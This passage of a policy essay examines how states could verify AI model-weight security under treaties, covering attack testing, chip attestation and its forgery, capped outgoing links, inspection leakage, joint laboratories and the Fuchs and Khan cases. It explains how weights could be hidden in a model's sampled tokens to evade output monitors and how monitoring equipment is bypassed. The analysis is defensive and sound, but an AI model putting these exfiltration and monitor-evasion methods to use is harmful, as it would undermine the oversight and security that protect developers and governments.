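Choosing where to put the dummy file is hard. If it's on separate servers, the developer can guard it better than the real weights, and testers learn very little about how secure the weights are. If it's next to the real weights, testers who can reach it can reach the weights too. The developer could also double its security staff for the week of the test, which is a good reason to run tests without warning.

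The testing team would probably be less capable than a state trying to steal the weights. No intelligence service would use its best zero-days in a demonstration for a rival, since the rival would fix the flaws and might find the same ones in its own targets. If the team fails to break in, that is decent evidence that the developer can keep out criminals, but poor evidence that it can keep out a state. If the team succeeds, it will have a working plan for stealing the weights, which stays dangerous until the developer fixes the flaw.

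AI could make it affordable to run many more tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the UK's test network cost $168, and at that price 300 runs would cost about $50,000. But one model may overlook the same weakness in every run, so testers would need several different models as well as people.

Using AI to carry out inspections might also limit what the other side learns. IFP describes "AI inspectors", trusted AI systems that would examine sensitive information, report only whether a party had broken the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, and a developer might show it a fake network. IFP considers no technology for verifying AI agreements mature, including this one. It optimistically estimates that barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side of the field in August 2026.

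### Attestation

With attestation, a chip provides the evidence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current hardware. When a protected machine starts, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The main processor and the AI chip each produce a report, and a remote party can check both before trusting the machine. The AI chip releases the session keys only if the reports are valid. The hardware then keeps the weights encrypted in the processor's memory and on the links between chips, and shields them inside the AI chip, so the server's operator can't read them.

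A developer could encrypt its weights and give the decryption key only to chips that pass this check. The signed reports would then let a foreign government confirm that approved chips running approved software had decrypted the weights. The government would learn which software and chips the developer uses but would not see the weights or enter the building.

The reports cover only the copies that go through this process. They can't rule out that the developer kept an unencrypted copy from training or gave the key to someone else. They also depend on the manufacturer, so China would have to trust signatures that trace back to Nvidia, an American company, and the United States would have to trust Chinese chip makers in the same way.

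Someone with access to the machine can also forge the evidence. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic, and extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. An attacker can use the stolen keys to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, which also undermines the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this type remain outside what its technology is meant to stop.

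*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers gave up some resistance to physical attack to protect large amounts of memory with little loss of speed, so someone has to assess the site separately. That tradeoff is defensible for a cloud company that secures its buildings, but in an agreement between rivals, the state that hosts the chips has full physical access to them. Thiergart and colleagues list other gaps, including that current chips cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data. Attestation is already useful against outside hackers and dishonest server operators, but it is weak evidence when the host government wants to cheat.

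### Monitoring the data that leaves a site

Monitoring outgoing data is the closest equivalent to the missile sensor. It works because model weights are large, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that their size makes them hard to move out of a data centre unnoticed. If a developer physically caps the speed of its outgoing connection, inspectors can examine the equipment and measure the speed without reading any of the data or learning anything that would help them get around the cap.

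A thief who controls the server could still hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a way to limit this. A model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server that knows the seed can run the same model on the same question and calculate which token the model should have chosen. Small differences between machines mean that the two servers don't always agree, so the thief can hide data only in choices that these differences could plausibly explain.

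In their test on a model with 30 billion weights, less than 0.5% of the traffic could carry hidden data without detection. They calculate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a server that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If traffic were also capped at Plan A's limit of about 1 megabyte per second, a thief who could use only 0.5% of it would need more than six years to copy the model.

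The estimate depends on the method working as well for frontier models as for the much smaller ones that Rinberg and colleagues tested. The checking server needs a copy of the weights to recalculate the answers, so a rival state acting as the Verifier can't run it on its own territory. The server has to stay inside the protected site or in a facility that both sides trust.

A monitored connection is also easy to bypass. A host government could lay a second cable, or an employee could carry the weights out on a 1-terabyte memory card the size of a fingernail. A missile is too large to smuggle out this way. To rule out either route, inspectors would have to stay at the site permanently, searching people at the doors and checking the building for other connections.

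Developers could make a site easier to check by designing it for that purpose. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities in which some links can physically carry data in only one direction and the most critical components are formally verified. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input, which testing can't do. It doesn't prove that the builders followed the design or that the guards are honest. RAND thinks such sites are possible today with proven technology. Because their software is fixed and their connections are limited, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These sites would run finished models, so a treaty would still need another way to check the places where developers train models.

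### Employees and spies

People who work at a site often know about its weaknesses long before an auditor does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips. Three of these rely on people instead of new hardware: whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence. All three could also help check weight security, and governments could start on them with little preparation.

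An employee could reveal a forgotten copy of the weights or an alarm that everyone ignores, either in an interview or as a whistleblower. How well this works depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. A government can coach employees for interviews and make whistleblowing very dangerous. Interviews also introduce a rival's officials to the people with access to the weights, which helps an intelligence service choose whom to recruit.

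A state can use its own intelligence services to check another's developers without permission. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. Weight security is much harder to observe. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't show whether the developer has patched its servers. Harack and colleagues think intelligence methods can reveal the broad shape of a country's computing and power infrastructure but are of limited use for learning what the computers do.

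Spies can get closer, but the other side can mislead them. IFP recommends that American agencies help AI companies track and mislead industrial espionage campaigns. If this works, it will also mislead a foreign intelligence service that only wants to know whether the companies are complying.

The best evidence that a country's weights are safe from spies would be that a rival's best spies had tried to steal them and failed. No treaty could use this evidence openly, because the rival would have to admit to attempts that the clause suggested earlier would ban. A rival that had succeeded would also have strong reason to conceal it.

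### When a state calls a transfer a theft

Suppose a treaty forbids state A from sharing its best model, and its ally, state B, wants a copy. An officer in A's security service tells B which account can reach the weights and on which night few people will be watching. B's hackers break in and copy the weights. State A reports a theft to the other parties within 72 hours, as the treaty requires, and protests to B, which denies everything.

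An audit can't distinguish this collusion from an ordinary theft, because the only difference is a private conversation between two governments. Auditors might have correctly found every required measure in place a week earlier, and the logs would record a real intrusion by foreign hackers. The protection for prompt reporting suggested earlier would even help A, so a treaty should withdraw it from any party that colluded.

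Other parties would have to determine whether A was negligent, had reasonable defences that failed, or colluded with B. The table shows what investigators might expect to find in each case.

| Evidence | Negligence | Failure despite reasonable care | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier audits and tests | Known faults that nobody fixed | Few faults, fixed quickly | Often good, with an unexplained exception shortly before the theft |
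| How the thief got in | An old flaw, or a copy that the developer had forgotten | A new flaw, or a skilled insider | Valid passwords or keys, perhaps with monitoring switched off |
| A's response | Slow and embarrassed | Saves the records, replaces keys, lets outsiders investigate | Limits the investigation and punishes nobody important |
| B's ability to run the model | Takes time, unless the thief also took the code | Takes time, unless the thief also took the code | Unusually fast, with the right code or help from A's engineers |
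| Relations between A and B | A imposes real costs on B | A imposes real costs on B | Cooperation continues as before |

None of this is conclusive. An innocent government might limit an investigation to protect other secrets in the building, as Iraq did. A government colluding with B could leave an old flaw unpatched for B to use, so that it seemed only negligent. It would have reason to do this if the treaty punished negligence less than collusion.

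The best evidence would come from people. Thiergart and colleagues want at least two people to authorise any critical operation on protected weights. If someone had released a key to B, the records should include the names of two potential witnesses, but investigators would need to be able to question them. In 2004 the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad and said he had acted without his government's approval. The government pardoned him the next day and refused to let foreign investigators question him in person. Experts still disagree about how much Pakistan's leaders knew.

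A treaty could avoid some of this difficulty by reducing the benefits of collusion instead of requiring proof of it. If investigators found B using A's model, A would have to cut B off from chips, technical help and new models until B stopped and let inspectors confirm it. This duty would apply whether A had been careless, unlucky or dishonest, and refusing would be a breach that everyone could see. The rule would be harsh on a government whose ally really had stolen its model, but such a government should want to respond strongly anyway. The rule would not help if B used the model secretly.

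### What governments could verify now

The grades in the table show what governments could establish with the methods available at the end of 2026. They are based on the assumptions that allies would admit one another's auditors and testers, and that rivals would accept a few inspectors at declared sites.

| Claim | Among allies | Between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| The state has security laws, a regulator and licences | Yes | Yes, on paper |
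| Declared sites have the required measures | Mostly, through shared audits | Partly; a cap on outgoing data is the easiest to show |
| The defences would stop criminals | Fairly well, through repeated attack tests | Only if both sides trust the testers |
| The defences would stop a leading intelligence service | No | No |
| There are no undeclared copies | No | No |
| A reported theft was not a secret transfer | Rarely | Rarely |

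Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They judge that governments cannot yet verify rules about data centre computations but could after five years of serious effort. Much of the hardware they propose would also help with weight security, particularly by making attestation harder to forge. It would be less useful for finding a copy of the weights that is never loaded onto a monitored chip.

The first two rows are mostly about whether a state is trying to secure its developers' weights. Such efforts leave evidence, such as new buildings, inspectors' salaries and fines for careless companies. Developers are also unlikely to adopt burdensome measures just for show, such as moving weights into an isolated enclave, which slows their own researchers' work. A rival could therefore become fairly confident that a government takes its duty seriously, even if it reveals little about how its defences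 work.

Successful security leaves much less evidence than a security failure. If nobody has reported a theft in five years, the defences may have worked, or a theft may have gone undetected. Allies can reduce this uncertainty a little by sharing intelligence on attempted thefts and on models found where they should not be. Rivals are unlikely to share that information, and each would suspect the other of leaving out its own operations.

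For the parties to a training cap, good evidence that everyone is trying to secure their model weights may be enough. If a treaty only restricts the use of dangerous models, its parties need evidence that the weights are actually secure, and they currently have no way to get it.

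## How inspection can leak weights and how designs try to prevent it

Thoroughly checking compliance with a cap on training may involve the same files that a thief wants. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven rely on on-site inspectors. Three would have someone rerun part of the declared work, which requires the developer's code and data and often its weights.

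### What inspectors need to see

If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic would reach the limit in about 28 hours. That is 3.9% of a month, but only 0.3% of a year. A developer could spread a banned run over the year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7% of the chips' time.

In the accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, the developer would keep a register of what its chips do, and inspectors would confirm that it is accurate. The two sides would then calculate whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation. The risk to weights comes from confirming the register and depends on how inspectors do it.

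| Check | What inspectors need | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that chips are switched off | Access to the building | Its layout and security routines |
| Confirm that links between groups of chips are slow | Access to the building and network equipment | The same, plus the network's design |
| Measure the chips' power use | Sensor readings | How busy the chips are |
| Read the declared code and data | Supervised access to both | Training methods and data |
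| Rerun some of the declared work | Code, data and checkpoints | The weights |

Checks that are less likely to leak weights are also less precise. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify what chips are doing if a state were trying to disguise it. Deceiving inspectors is much harder if the computation is rerun, but whoever reruns it needs a working copy of the model.

### Two versions of MIRI's treaty

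MIRI has published two versions of its proposed treaty, one alongside a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the other as a November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues. Both require approval for declared training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer must submit its training code, give the treaty's staff supervised access to its data, and provide checkpoints on request, including the finished model. The two versions have very different rules on what happens to this information.

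The book's version prohibits the agency from sharing information about a declared run unless it finds a violation, in which case it must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. The November draft has the technical body routinely share information about declared runs with the United States and China. A later article in the draft requires it to pass on everything it receives or generates to those two governments, without filtering.

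The November rule has a sensible motive. Scher and colleagues believe that the US and Chinese governments will both want to verify the agreement through their own analysis, and a government that is told only "no violation" has to trust the agency's staff. But under the rule, a checkpoint that reaches the technical body could end up with both governments. If France joined, a French developer might have to submit a model that both governments would receive, while France would have no matching right to American or Chinese models.

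The November draft bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a training facility, but developers must still send checkpoints to the technical body on request, and the body can test models at its own premises. Another article bars parties from getting access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. If a checkpoint counts as information, this conflicts with the duty to pass on all information. A lawyer could argue that the specific rule about models overrides the general one, but an intelligence service that wanted the model would argue the opposite. The drafters could resolve the conflict with one sentence excluding weights from the duty to share.

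For new models, a leak would expose fairly little. Developers commonly train on about 20 tokens of text per weight. At six operations per weight per token, 10²⁴ FLOP then produces a model with about 91 billion weights. A 1-gigabit-per-second line could transmit those weights, at one byte each, in 12 minutes. But DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much computation to train, and anyone can download it, so few governments would take great risks to steal the smaller model.

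Post-training of existing models is a bigger problem. The same reporting rule applies to post-training runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, and a full checkpoint from one of these runs contains the whole model. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10²² FLOP updating a closed model that originally took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The checkpoint contains the results of 2,000 times more computation than the reportable run used. The treaty's low thresholds therefore don't keep frontier weights away from the technical body. Even under the book's version, the agency could accumulate models well worth stealing.

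### Checking fingerprints instead of files

Privacy-preserving designs try to give a rival good evidence without giving it the files. They use cryptographic hashes as fingerprints. A developer that sends a hash commits to one exact file without revealing its contents.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives a detailed working draft of such a system for MIRI. With checkpoints added, so that it can also cover training, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

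1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of chips, and calculate hashes of it. The developer also hashes its weights, code and checkpoints. Only the hashes go to the foreign government.
2. The developer keeps the original files and lists which job each set of hashes belongs to.
3. The foreign government picks some of the hashes at random, perhaps months later.
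4. The developer loads the matching files into a sealed test cluster, which hashes them again. If the developer has changed a file, the hashes don't match.
5. The test cluster repeats the work. For training, it could start from one checkpoint, process the declared data and see whether it arrives at the next checkpoint.
6. The cluster releases a pass or a fail, and nothing else.

Random samples are enough because a banned training run leaves many false records. If a developer misreports a fraction p of its records, then k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In the 10,000-chip example, a developer hiding a banned run over a year would falsify about 0.3% of the records, and roughly 930 checks would catch it 95% of the time. The number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the data centre.

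The verdicts themselves could hardly leak a model. Even if a rigged test made every verdict reveal one bit of the weights, a 1-terabyte model would take about 22,000 years to leak at a million verdicts a day. Smaller secrets such as encryption keys are more exposed. A key is often only 256 bits long, so a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights might need only 256 rigged verdicts to decrypt it. Cankaya's design therefore keeps even encrypted copies of confidential files inside the developer's site, and the two sides agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

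A failed check doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Cankaya notes that a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit, and that test software can misjudge an unusual case. The two governments would need to agree on a procedure for investigating failures, in which the developer reveals more at each stage. A rival could cause false alarms to trigger this procedure and learn more than whether a check passed or failed.

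*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a way to avoid repeating a whole calculation.

A 2026 paper describes a check in which the developer commits to its weights and to every intermediate number the model calculates for an answer. The checker picks a random path from the output back to the input and confirms that each number on the path follows from the ones before it. This takes much less computation than a full rerun, but the checker sees the weights along the path. A path of 100 steps with 10,000 weights each would reveal up to a million weights, or one millionth of a trillion-weight model. Rivals would have to limit the number of checks or run them in a sealed cluster.

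### Where to rerun the work

The test cluster has to hold real weights, so both sides need to trust it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and secure together. Each side could inspect the hardware and the code without seeing the other's data. The foreign government could also bring secret tests that the developer couldn't prepare for.

A neutral centre would hold several countries' most valuable model weights in one place, and the countries would have to transfer them there. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Harack and colleagues suggest that states could delay verification to ease their security concerns. A six-month delay would make any leaked weights much less valuable in a race, but it would make little difference under a long freeze.

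Cankaya would put the test cluster inside the developer's own data centre, cut off from every other network. The cluster might need only three racks of servers. The developer's side, the foreign government and a third party would each supply a machine that it trusts, made from separately sourced parts. All three machines would receive the same files and do the same work, and no result could leave the cluster unless their results matched.

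Inspection could leak weights because a rival government's machine would be reading them inside the developer's building. To limit this risk, the design lets the machine send data out only through an optical fibre that the developer can monitor. A splitter, made by fusing strands of glass, gives the developer an identical copy of everything the machine transmits. The developer's equipment then retransmits the signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself. A second splitter lets the rival government confirm that the developer hasn't altered the result. Both sides can inspect the glass under a microscope, which is far easier than inspecting a modern chip.

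Cankaya advises against trying to build a chip that both governments trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves no extra circuits for an inspector to find. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

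### Secure chips and the other layers

Secure chips could in principle make a separate test cluster unnecessary. They would run only code that both governments had approved, and would hide the data from both. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Security researchers have already extracted keys from protected processors in the laboratory. A rival could use such a flaw both to forge the evidence and to expose the weights.

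Secure chips may also reveal too little to be useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that the chips cannot yet support detailed workload checks without someone looking directly at the customer's code or data, although the technology is getting closer.

Baker and colleagues would therefore combine six layers of verification, each of which could eventually detect violations on its own.

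| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip ran | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work explains the chips' total activity | Probably needs trusted clusters for reruns |
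| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts reveal | Other countries find it hard to confirm |

More layers of verification make cheating harder, but they can also create new ways to steal model weights. A network tap inside a cluster may handle the weights, so a compromised tap would be very useful for spying. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that careless verification could expose sensitive information. They want both sides to vet the taps and sensors extensively, and would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

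### What is ready

None of the three main reports describes the full technical system as ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They were more hopeful about attaching a secure processor to an existing AI chip. The processor could record the chip's activity and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

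Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could probably get around the three technical layers until research had advanced substantially. Until then, that leaves the three layers that rely on people. In a report from the same month, Harack and colleagues allowed a few years for the whole task. They estimated that new monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to build and deploy, while new features inside chips would take several years to spread.

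The work published in 2026 consists of designs and tests of components. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a device that would hash all traffic crossing a data centre's boundary and remove hidden messages from its metadata. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. They expect a small team could build a hardware demonstration in a few months, and note that existing network equipment performs similar tasks at full speed.

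The device would not stop a thief from hiding stolen weights in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape detection. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is busy and the thief controls all the answers. Software that removes the small differences between machines could prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek released such software for one of its leading models in 2026.

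The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun testing a way to show that a machine's memory holds nothing hidden. The inspector fills the memory with random numbers and then demands some of them back within a very short time. If the machine had kept other data, it would not have room for all the numbers. Cankaya estimates that the test would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers, and hours for their storage drives. The test could show that a test cluster kept no weights after an inspection, but it could not rule out that someone had copied them elsewhere beforehand.

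Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The November draft takes this approach and would initially give inspectors ongoing access to the chips. This is bad for weight security because the agreement would need the most intrusive inspections in its first years, when developers are least able to protect their weights from the inspectors.

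A treaty that started soon could rely on cruder checks instead. Scher and Thiergart think slow links between groups of chips would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. The November draft also requires a party to switch off any AI hardware that inspectors cannot otherwise verify. Idle chips would cost their owner a lot of money, but inspectors can confirm that they are off without seeing any weights.

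## Joint laboratories and shared data centres

Governments would have fewer foreign sites to inspect if they trained their most powerful models together in a jointly owned laboratory. Several proposals would do this to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people can. They differ most in whether other developers would have to stop building it. This also determines how much a shared laboratory would protect weights, because if private companies kept competing with it, the laboratory would add another site from which a frontier model could be stolen.

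Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a European-led institution. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative draft from the research organisation Forethought, describes a project modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat.

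| | MAGIC | CFG's CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The consortium, preferably at one site | Presumably the institution | Nine founding states, each with part of the encrypted weights |
| Who uses the models | The consortium's researchers; members share the benefits | In-house teams, with academic and industrial partners | Members; other countries in good standing can buy restricted access |
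| Who guards the site | Unsettled; the host might be Singapore | Presumably the institution and its host countries | Presumably the founding states that host the data centres |
| Outside developers | May not train above about 10²⁴ FLOP | May compete | Need permission above 10²⁷ FLOP |

### A laboratory with a monopoly

MAGIC's members would make cloud companies block large training runs. They would also stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

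The laboratory would have no internet connection. Its researchers would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for leaking secrets. They could not do similar work after leaving. *Taking control* (2023), which sets out a later version of the proposal, adds regular tests for vulnerabilities.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore because it is stable, has technical expertise and gets on well with both the United States and China. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would allow more varied research but be harder to secure.

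They admit that including more countries could make the laboratory less secure. They therefore propose that many countries join the ban on outside training but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. The other members would receive scientific discoveries and, later, a share of the economic gains, but they would have to trust a laboratory whose work most of them could not observe.

### The CERN model

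CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy traces the idea of a "CERN for AI" to a 2017 speech by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. People now use the label for very different plans.

CFG's institution would train large models of its own. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, CFG estimated that the institution would need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, at no more than five sites, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries whose data protection and rule of law could make them trusted brokers. By contrast, Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a safety research body that would need special access to companies' models, and the companies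 would still have to guard the weights.

CERN itself is a poor model for secrecy because it has never had to protect a file from a major power's spies. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

A European laboratory would not reduce the number of places that hold frontier weights unless other developers stopped, though it might be worth building for other reasons. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the versions that would improve safety, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. It argues instead for a treaty with red lines, followed by a verification body. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, is more sympathetic to the idea but thinks the lack of a detailed plan is the biggest obstacle to support.

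### Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites. Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, explains that the United States led the project and began with 60.1% of the votes in 1964, but could not make important decisions alone because they required another 12.5%.

Under Forethought's proposal, the project's founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight would share 15%. Releasing a model's weights would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI would develop the models under contract, so their employees would work on weights owned by the project.

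Outside developers would keep much more freedom than under MAGIC. A company in a member state could train a model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 900 times MAGIC's limit, without the project's permission. Each government would still need its own rules for guarding such models.

The original Intelsat also gave members free access to its inventions and technical data. The same access would be a serious weakness in an AI project, because a member could use the methods to train a rival model. Hadshar suggests giving full access to a few founders and less to everyone else.

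### One perimeter

Replacing several developers with one joint laboratory could make theft less likely by reducing the number of targets. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers have equally dangerous models and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single laboratory with the same 10% risk would be much safer, but intelligence services that had divided their efforts among five targets would now concentrate on one. The laboratory would still be an improvement as long as its own annual risk stayed below 41%.

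A shared budget should help keep the risk down, because the members could pay for one isolated site with excellent guards instead of several mediocre ones. However, Forethought also wants to spend the pooled money on training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would make the model more worth stealing.

Members with staff inside the laboratory could watch its security every day, so they would depend less on certificates and occasional inspections. They would still have to check that nobody was training a banned model elsewhere. A neutral data centre used only for verification would give them much less daily contact, but it would also put fewer people near the weights.

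The main argument against a joint laboratory is that it recruits insiders from every member state. Scher and Thiergart argue that if weights stay in a few places, another party must be able to verify that the weights are safe from insiders, and a joint laboratory does make that inspection easier. Forethought lists weaker information security among the drawbacks of an international project compared with a purely American one, though it expects government involvement to improve on the security of private companies.

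Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, as evidence that large organisations can keep secrets. The project involved about 130,000 people at its peak, yet the US military hid the nature of the work from the public, though it failed to hide it from the Soviet government.

### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. According to the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2020), he received British security clearance to work on the atomic bomb from 1941 and joined the Manhattan Project in the United States two years later. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that it had vetted him.

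Fuchs worked in the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and came to know its design thoroughly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Klaus Fuchs (1911–1988)*. The publisher Pen and Sword says he gave his Soviet contact a sketch of the bomb with its components and dimensions in June 1945, just before the first test. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one.

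American codebreakers identified Fuchs from Soviet messages. He confessed in January 1950, more than four and a half years after handing over the sketch, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The United States, Britain and Canada, the three wartime partners, suspended their talks on atomic cooperation.

Compartmentalising information would have done little to stop Fuchs because his job required the information he stole. Watching for staff who favoured their own government would not have helped either, since he was a British citizen spying for a country outside the project. In his confession, extracted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said that at first he meant only to tell the Russians that work on the bomb was under way. Vetting people when they join cannot detect what they will later decide to do.

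The wartime partners also lost control of knowledge without any spying. In 1946 the US Congress ended most sharing of atomic information, even with Britain. British scientists had already gone home with what they learned at Los Alamos, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. A joint AI laboratory would face the same problem whenever a member withdrew, because that member's scientists would leave with what they had learned.

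In one respect, weights are easier to secure than a bomb design, which Fuchs could describe in a few pages. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers, so a physical cap on outgoing data could stop a spy from sending out the weights. It could not stop the spy from explaining how to train them, so a joint laboratory needs limits on its members' chips as well as site security. Those limits should still apply to a member that leaves.

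### A. Q. Khan

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco in 1971 to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can produce either reactor fuel or material for bombs. A year later a Dutch subcontractor, FDO, hired the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan.

The Dutch authorities barely checked him. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that he filled in a questionnaire and claimed that he would soon become a Dutch citizen. *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, shows how the mistakes accumulated:

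- His clearance covered only "restricted" documents, but a misunderstanding led FDO to give him secret ones.
- All three governments had to approve anyone from a fourth country, but the Dutch did not tell the joint body responsible.
- He spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge, and could take documents home to work on.

Khan also asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings. One of them, the technician Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions and later lost his job. FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work in October 1975, and he soon left for Pakistan with secret blueprints. From there, he kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for more information. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him because they wanted to keep watching him.

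A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned and he never served any of his sentence. The designs helped Pakistan build a bomb and later reached Iran and Libya. MAGIC's threat of prison would be no more effective against a researcher whose government wanted what he knew.

Germany lost its centrifuge design because of decisions by a Dutch company and Dutch officials. In a joint AI laboratory, one country's careless cloud contractor could similarly lose a model that all the members had paid for. The members would need a common standard for contractors, and each should have a veto over who gets access. They should also protect whistleblowers like Frits Veerman.

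### Centrifuges in sealed units

Urenco's governments later separated the right to use a centrifuge from the right to know how it works. A separate company, ETC, now holds the technology and supplies the machines. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes the plants in Europe and the United States as "black boxes", because even the firms that run them cannot see the technology inside. However, people who assembled the machines received some secret design information, as did American nuclear regulators, who needed it to judge the plants' safety.

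Two treaties support this arrangement. The Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005 by France and the three original partners, appears in the UK government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). A committee of the four governments takes every decision unanimously. Owning shares in ETC does not in itself give access to secrets, and each country must promptly tell the others if secrets are lost or it reasonably suspects that they have been. If a country withdraws, its duties to protect the technology continue until the parties agree on new arrangements.

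The UK government's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012) covers plants in the United States that were planned after the first one. Its duties continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the technology remains under American control. An AI project could copy that clause almost word for word, replacing "technology" with "weights".

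It could also copy the sealed unit by giving each member locked servers that run the model and return answers without revealing the weights. A tamper-resistant device inside, called a hardware security module, would hold the decryption key and erase it if anyone opened the case. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that even rivals could develop common specifications for such devices, since doing so would not require sharing any weights.

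If a member withdrew, the project could stop renewing the servers' permission to run. If the member seized the servers, the outcome would depend on whether it could extract the weights before the hardware erased the key. A failure of this protection would be worse than with centrifuges, because a country that opened a centrifuge would still have to learn to build thousands, while it could use a stolen model immediately. Sealed servers make more sense among allies than between rivals, because there are known attacks on protected processors.

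### Splitting the key

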